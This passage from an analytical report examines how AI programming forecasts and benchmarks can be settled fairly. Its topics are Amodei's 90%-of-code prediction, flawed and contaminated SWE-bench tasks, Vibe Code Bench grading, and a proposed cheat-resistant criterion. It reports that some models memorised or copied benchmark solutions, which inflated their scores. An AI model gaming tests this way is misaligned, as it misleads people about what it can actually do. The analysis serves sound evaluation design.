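These experts may not have known what models could do. They may also have had a higher standard in mind, such as code that works every time for any simple algorithm. Alexander considers whether they were confused to find milestones on the list that AI had already reached, and checks this against five that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey. The experts had predicted that those five would take between four and ten years. They were badly wrong even about milestones AI had not yet reached, which makes ignorance of recent progress the likelier explanation. This doesn't rule out a higher standard, because the same judges decided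 that ChatGPT had met those five.

Alexander reports that all three judges agreed on one milestone, playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In 2019, the AI system Pluribus beat professional players, including a former champion. It never won the World Series, so the judges had to accept that it could have.

Other verdicts differed between Alexander's two tables. The table for the 2016 survey lists AI as able to build a 3D model of a scene from a video (since 2021) and to transcribe speech in a variety of accents as well as a human (since 2022). The table for the 2022 survey lists both as not yet achieved. The wording of the speech milestone leaves room for disagreement because it doesn't specify which human or which accents. The choice also affects how accurate the experts look, since accepting both milestones would raise Alexander's count of those that arrived earlier than the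 2022 group expected from nine to eleven.

Small differences in wording affected the forecasts before anyone judged them. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a median date of 2061 when asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when asked when machines could do so for every occupation. Grace had regarded these as two versions of the same question.

### "90 percent of the code"

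The best-known prediction about AI and programming had no written conditions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it on 10 March 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

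The deadline for the 90% was therefore 10 September 2025 at the latest. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it, and whether the forecast came true depends heavily on both. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction as applied to all code everywhere, and Claude gave it an F. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, chose the more charitable reading that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. It relied partly on private conversations with employees, so its figures are rough.

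| What "the code" covers | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Was Amodei right? |
|---|---|---|
| All code written anywhere | About 40%, by Claude's estimate | No |
| All code that people put into use | 20% to 25%, by Claude's estimate | No |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared projects | About 50% | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Perhaps |
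| Merged code in a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Yes |

Amodei moved between these readings too. In September 2025 he put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research concluded that the prediction had probably failed. That seems right, because most people who hear that AI writes 90% of a company's code would think of the code the company keeps.

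The twelve-month prediction is harder to judge because of the word "may". It would be true even if Amodei had thought the chance was only 20%. By January 2026, AI was writing all of the code for some programmers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny of Claude Code hadn't written any code in more than two months. But one engineer's working habits aren't enough to judge a claim about a whole company or the world.

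Anthropic eventually published a more official figure when it filed to sell shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude") reported it on 27 October. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, from the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), states more exactly that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. On the reading Redwood Research used, Amodei's 90% had therefore come true within 18 months, three times the upper end of his range. Redwood Research had estimated 9 to 15 months, and the September figure doesn't show when Anthropic first passed 90%.

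The same filing reports that in the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, the 10% written by people would be 4.5 times each engineer's whole output in 2024. It seems unlikely that engineers with such capable agents are typing several times more code than before. For them to write no more than they did in 2024, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. Either Claude's share was well above 90%, or the two figures count different things.

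Google DeepMind's figures from the same month seem to show the opposite. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both companies' figures could be true of the same workplace. Suppose a team uses AI to write 100 changes of 100 lines each, and a person rewrites ten lines in 88 of them. People have then taken part in 88% of the changes, although AI has written about 91% of the lines.

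Anthropic's AI does much less when measured by the share of work it leads. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reported in September that Claude was leading about a quarter of the work on those models. Leading a project includes deciding what to do next, and people can keep doing that after they stop writing code.

None of these numbers measures how much faster the work goes. Redwood Research argues that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of little value, which raises AI's share of the code without adding much useful output. In 2025 it guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. *AI safety forecasting questions* would avoid this problem by measuring labour in hours. If a project that once took ten hours now takes six, 40% of the work has been automated, no matter how many lines the AI wrote.

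An outsider can reduce later arguments by publishing a precise interpretation of a forecast before the result is known. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written more than a year before that deadline, Redwood Research proposed to count the prediction as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do things such as carry out AI research with virtually no human help and do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance and invited anyone who thought it had misread Anthropic to correct it.

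## How can a milestone be written so that it can be settled?

People who disagree about AI need a criterion that both sides would apply in the same way, and meeting it has to be good evidence of the ability they were arguing about. Amodei's 90% forecast was unclear because he never specified whose code he meant. A forecast about a ProgramBench score can be clear, but the clinic's manager may learn very little from it about booking systems.

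### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its name suggests. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as personality. The ability to build software can't be measured directly either, so a benchmark score is only a proxy for it. The quality of that proxy depends on the benchmark's tasks and how they are marked.

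For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
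| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, meaning that the quality being measured had several possible definitions or no clear one. "Complex", "robust" and "reliable" would surely be in that half. Only 5.7% of the benchmarks were about writing code, and none was recent enough to include MirrorCode or ProgramBench, so the figures don't describe the benchmarks in this report. But the same shortcuts are tempting in software. Bean and colleagues warn against reusing exams written for people without calculators, because those exams use easy numbers and a model may fail on harder ones. Open-source projects with good tests are a similarly convenient source of programming tasks, but they differ from the clinic, where two receptionists know the rules and there are no tests.

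Two benchmarks with different names may also measure much the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two reasoning benchmarks often agreed no more closely than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. One possible explanation is that stronger models do better at most things. The study used only tasks with a single question and answer, so coding agents might show a different pattern. Still, anyone who cites one benchmark for "building" and another for "maintenance" should check that the second adds information.

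### SWE-bench Verified at 95%

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known case of AI reaching a high score without settling the claim that the score was meant to support. In each task, an agent receives a written report of a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before programmers fixed it. The agent changes the code without seeing the tests. Some tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else broke. The original SWE-bench dates from 2023. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as the Verified set, which soon became a standard measure of progress in software engineering.

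In June 2026 Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had stopped publishing its own scores four months earlier, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

One problem is that many of the tests were wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. About a third of the audited tasks had tests that required details the description didn't mention. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features nobody had asked for.

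The other reason is that models had been trained on the answers. The projects are public, and companies train on public code. OpenAI used a model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the description, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from Django's release notes.

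These flaws make a very high score look suspicious. OpenAI's percentages imply about 82 flawed tasks, which it described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. If Fable 5 solved 475 of the 500 tasks, it must have solved at least 57 of those 82. It may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, but an obvious alternative is that it remembered the solutions. The 95% is good evidence that AI can fix described problems in famous Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can do a software engineer's job. Fable 5.1 scored only 38.8% on Specific Labs' ten tasks from private code.

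OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark into a public set, a held-out set and a commercial set drawn from 18 private codebases. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation. This time, a common fault was that tests checked too little and let incomplete work pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

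### Vibe Code Bench: from under 20% to 90%, then 75%

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the clinic's situation. It consists of 100 web applications for an agent to build from scratch, each from a short specification in non-technical language. They include a habit tracker for one person, a parking-space finder and a company's purchase-approval system. More than a quarter need to take payments or send email. The agent has up to five hours. A second AI then opens the finished application in a browser and works through a fixed list of tests, such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out.

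When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, Vals AI, which runs the benchmark, gave it 90.35% and noted that no model had reached 20% six months earlier. Part of that rise may come from changes to the benchmark rather than better models, because in February Vals AI made the specifications clearer, improved the testing agent and reran every model. Tran and colleagues reported a best score of 61.8% after those changes, so the rise to 90% by June is still very fast.

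However, the 90% figure is the average share of tests that each application passed, not the share of applications that worked. A test counted as passed if 90% of its steps succeeded. Suppose one of the clinic's tests has ten steps, and the last checks that the booked slot no longer appears as free. A program that failed only that step would still pass the test.

On 23 November Vals AI began to require every step. According to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), the new grader re-marked the same applications, and Fable 5's score is now 75.30%. The update also removed unfair tests and failures caused by the testing agent, which should have raised scores, so the stricter standard alone may have lowered Fable 5's score by more than 15 points. A bet that AI would reach 90% on Vibe Code Bench by the end of 2026 would have looked won in June, but in early December the best score on the leaderboard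 was Claude Fable 5.2's 83.52%.

The choice of grader can matter even more. Tran and colleagues had people and several models grade the same 18 applications step by step. Pairs of people agreed on 89% to 94% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the official grader at the time, agreed with people on 86%, but GPT-5.2 agreed with them on only 36%.

Vibe Code Bench also doesn't test security, code quality or what happens when the user asks for changes. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) covers the last of these by having agents extend 17 web products through 241 feature requests. A browser agent tests the products only once they are finished, and a build counts only if it passes every test. The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Catasta works at Replit, which sells a coding agent and uses the benchmark to choose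 its models.

### Precise criteria and broad ones

"A model scores 90% on Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1" is a precise criterion, and anyone can look up whether it has been met. But a company could meet it by training a model on thousands of web applications built with the few tools the benchmark prescribes, and the model might be no better at anything else. "Small firms can rely on AI for their software" is much closer to what people care about, and such training wouldn't be enough to make it true, but honest judges could disagree about whether it is true.

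A writer can add a precise condition for each loophole. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) does this for migrations, in which an agent moves a whole program from an old technology to a newer one. Ordinary tests check only that the program still behaves the same, so an agent can pass by copying the old code. The benchmark therefore audits whether the migration took place, then runs the behaviour tests, and then has other coding agents check the result. Precise conditions work well for loopholes that somebody has already noticed, but a criterion still needs a judge with some freedom to object when an agent exploits a new one.

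### Five ways to make a criterion harder to cheat

Drawing the tasks at random after the deadline prevents companies from preparing for particular tasks and stops either side from choosing convenient ones. The pool they are drawn from has to be private, or the answers may already be in the models' training data. Keeping a fixed set of tasks secret is a weaker precaution, because every test of a commercial model sends those tasks through its developer's computers. Catasta took this approach, publishing eight of the 17 products and holding back nine.

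Hidden tests also need testing. Running them on a dummy program, as ProgramBench did, exposes only the weakest ones. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* adds checks for duplicated tests, unfairness and ways to cheat. Planting subtle faults in a working program, as TestSuiteBench did, shows much better whether the tests check enough. Tests that reject correct programs are harder to detect with one reference program, because it passes tests based on its own behaviour. Vals AI aimed for specifications from which independent developers could build an application that passes every test. Hiring two developers to build from a specification would show whether it meets that aim.

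A human baseline replaces "bug-free" with a standard that somebody has met. Such a baseline is now harder to obtain because most professional programmers use AI. Software from before 2025 is a convenient source, since people wrote nearly all of it themselves.

Judges should be independent of both sides and know in advance what happens if they disagree. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers judged each suspect task before seeing the automatic analysis, and disagreements went to a further review. The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, while a researcher working with AI agents marked 200, so the choice of judges affected the result. Reviewing only some decisions can also bias the result. Vals AI now has a second model review every failure on Vibe Code Bench but not every pass, which corrects mistakes that hurt the AI and leaves those that help it.

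Graded levels make a single disputed test matter less. With one threshold, a dispute over whether a date should have appeared in bold can decide the whole bet. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *NL2Repo-Pro* that a single verdict on a large program misses partial success, while the share of tests passed can overstate how much works. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that scores each task from 0 to 100% and runs each model five times. A bet can instead count whole programs and set named levels for different ranges of the total.

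### A complete criterion

Here is a criterion for the claim that AI can build and maintain a medium-sized business application. It assumes a firm like the clinic, with no programmer of its own.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| System | A model and harness that anyone could buy on 31 December 2028, used through an ordinary customer account |
| Task pool | At least 300 private applications that firms paid people to build before 2025. Each has 20,000 to 100,000 lines of human-written code, three or more kinds of user, and a link to an outside service such as payments |
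| Number of tasks | 30, which the judges draw at random after the deadline |
| Input | Up to ten pages of requirements in plain English, and an employee who can't program but will answer questions |
| Permitted help | The internet, published libraries and anything supplied with the harness. The employee may report faults noticed while using the program. Nobody else may advise the agent or edit the code |
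| Budget | $5,000 and two weeks for the first version, then $5,000 for all later changes |
| Changes | 24 requests from the firm's own records, four for each of six months |
| Hidden tests | Testers write them from the requirements and requests before the agent starts, and mark the critical ones. The tests must catch at least 45 of 50 planted faults, and a corrected copy of the human-built program must pass them all |
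| Pass standard | At delivery and at the end of each month, the program passes every critical test and fails no more of the others than the original human-built version did at the same stage |
| Attempts | One per application. The agent may discard drafts, and only what it hands over counts |
| Judges | Three experienced developers. Each side names one, and those two choose the third |
| Disagreements | The judges vote separately on any disputed test, without knowing whose program failed it. Two votes decide. If two of them find the requirement unclear, the test doesn't count for either program |
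| Result | 27 to 30 successes: "dependably". 20 to 26: "usually". 1 to 19: "sometimes" |

A test is critical if the fault it checks for would lose or expose data, charge someone the wrong amount or stop the firm's work. A test for double booking at the clinic is critical, but a test that the calendar starts on the right day is not.

The size limits refer to the human-built version, so an agent gains nothing by writing more lines. The budget is generous compared with the average of $22 that Fable 5.2 costs per Vibe Code Bench application, although those applications are much smaller. AI fees for thirty applications would be at most $300,000, and the testers and judges would probably cost more.

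A system that succeeds with 90% of firms would have a 65% chance of reaching 27 successes, and one that succeeds with 70% would have about a 1% chance. A system that succeeds half the time would have a 5% chance of reaching 20.

The requests arrive one at a time, and the agent doesn't know what comes next. If the clinic were in the draw, one request from each month might be:

| Month | Request |
|---|---|
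| 1 | Add a sixth doctor, who works only on Tuesdays and Fridays |
| 2 | Let parents book for their children |
| 3 | Move to the text-message company's new service before it shuts down the old one |
| 4 | Bring in two years of appointments from a second clinic |
| 5 | Close a security hole in the calendar library |
| 6 | Charge for missed appointments, unless the clinic moved the appointment |

The testers don't have to wait six months, because after each request they can move the program's clock forward about a week and replay a week of simulated use. This fills the database and reveals faults that depend on the date, such as a security certificate that expires after 90 days.

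### Trying to defeat it

A company might try to pass without having the ability. Training on the answers wouldn't work, because the code is private and nobody knows which firms the judges will draw. Publishing the best of many attempts wouldn't work either, because each application gets only one attempt. Weak tests would make passing easier, but the planted faults limit how weak the tests can be.

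A better trick is to build most of the software in advance. Suppose the company employs 200 programmers throughout 2028 to write a private toolkit for business applications, with finished modules for bookings, invoices, stock, staff rotas and permissions. It sells the toolkit as part of its harness. In January the agent reads each firm's requirements, picks the right modules, adjusts the settings and writes a little code to join them. It succeeds with 28 of the 30 firms.

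Every rule in the table allows this. The customers would be happy, and the result would be evidence that firms can get software this way. But people wrote most of the code, so it wouldn't show that AI can build a medium-sized application. Marcus probably banned gluing libraries together to rule out this kind of trick.

A sceptic who lost the bet could still object that the pool of firms was unrepresentative. Firms that agree to share private code and have kept their old change requests may be unusually well organised, with clearer requirements than most. A random draw from that pool represents only the firms in it. The judges could reduce this problem by inviting firms at random from a business register and publishing how many refused, but they couldn't force any firm to take part.

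### One repair

The toolkit is the more serious problem, because it would let a company pass without AI doing the work. The repair replaces the rule on permitted help with a narrower one and adds an audit:

*The finished program may contain code that the agent wrote after the draw, and libraries that at least 1,000 unrelated public projects were already using a year before the deadline. The judges trace where the rest came from. If a critical test passes only because of other code, the application fails.*

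The agent can still use an ordinary calendar library, as a human contractor would. The company can't get round the rule by publishing its toolkit the day before the deadline. If it publishes the toolkit early enough for 1,000 other projects to adopt it, the toolkit has become an ordinary library that human programmers can use too.

The drawback of the repair is that the company would fail the audit even if agents had written the whole toolkit in 2028 without human help. Accepting such toolkits would mean proving that no person had contributed to them, which would be much harder than checking code written under the judges' supervision. Making the agent write the modules again is simpler, and $5,000 should be enough for that.

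The company could also train its model on the private toolkit, so that the agent reproduces the modules from memory after the draw, and the judges might never notice. This is less troubling than supplying the modules ready-made, because the agent would still have to fit them to 30 unfamiliar firms and keep them working through 24 changes each. Human developers also reuse what they remember from earlier projects. A judge who wants to exclude memory would need a pool of applications unlike anything firms usually buy, and success on those would be weaker evidence that AI can build ordinary business software.
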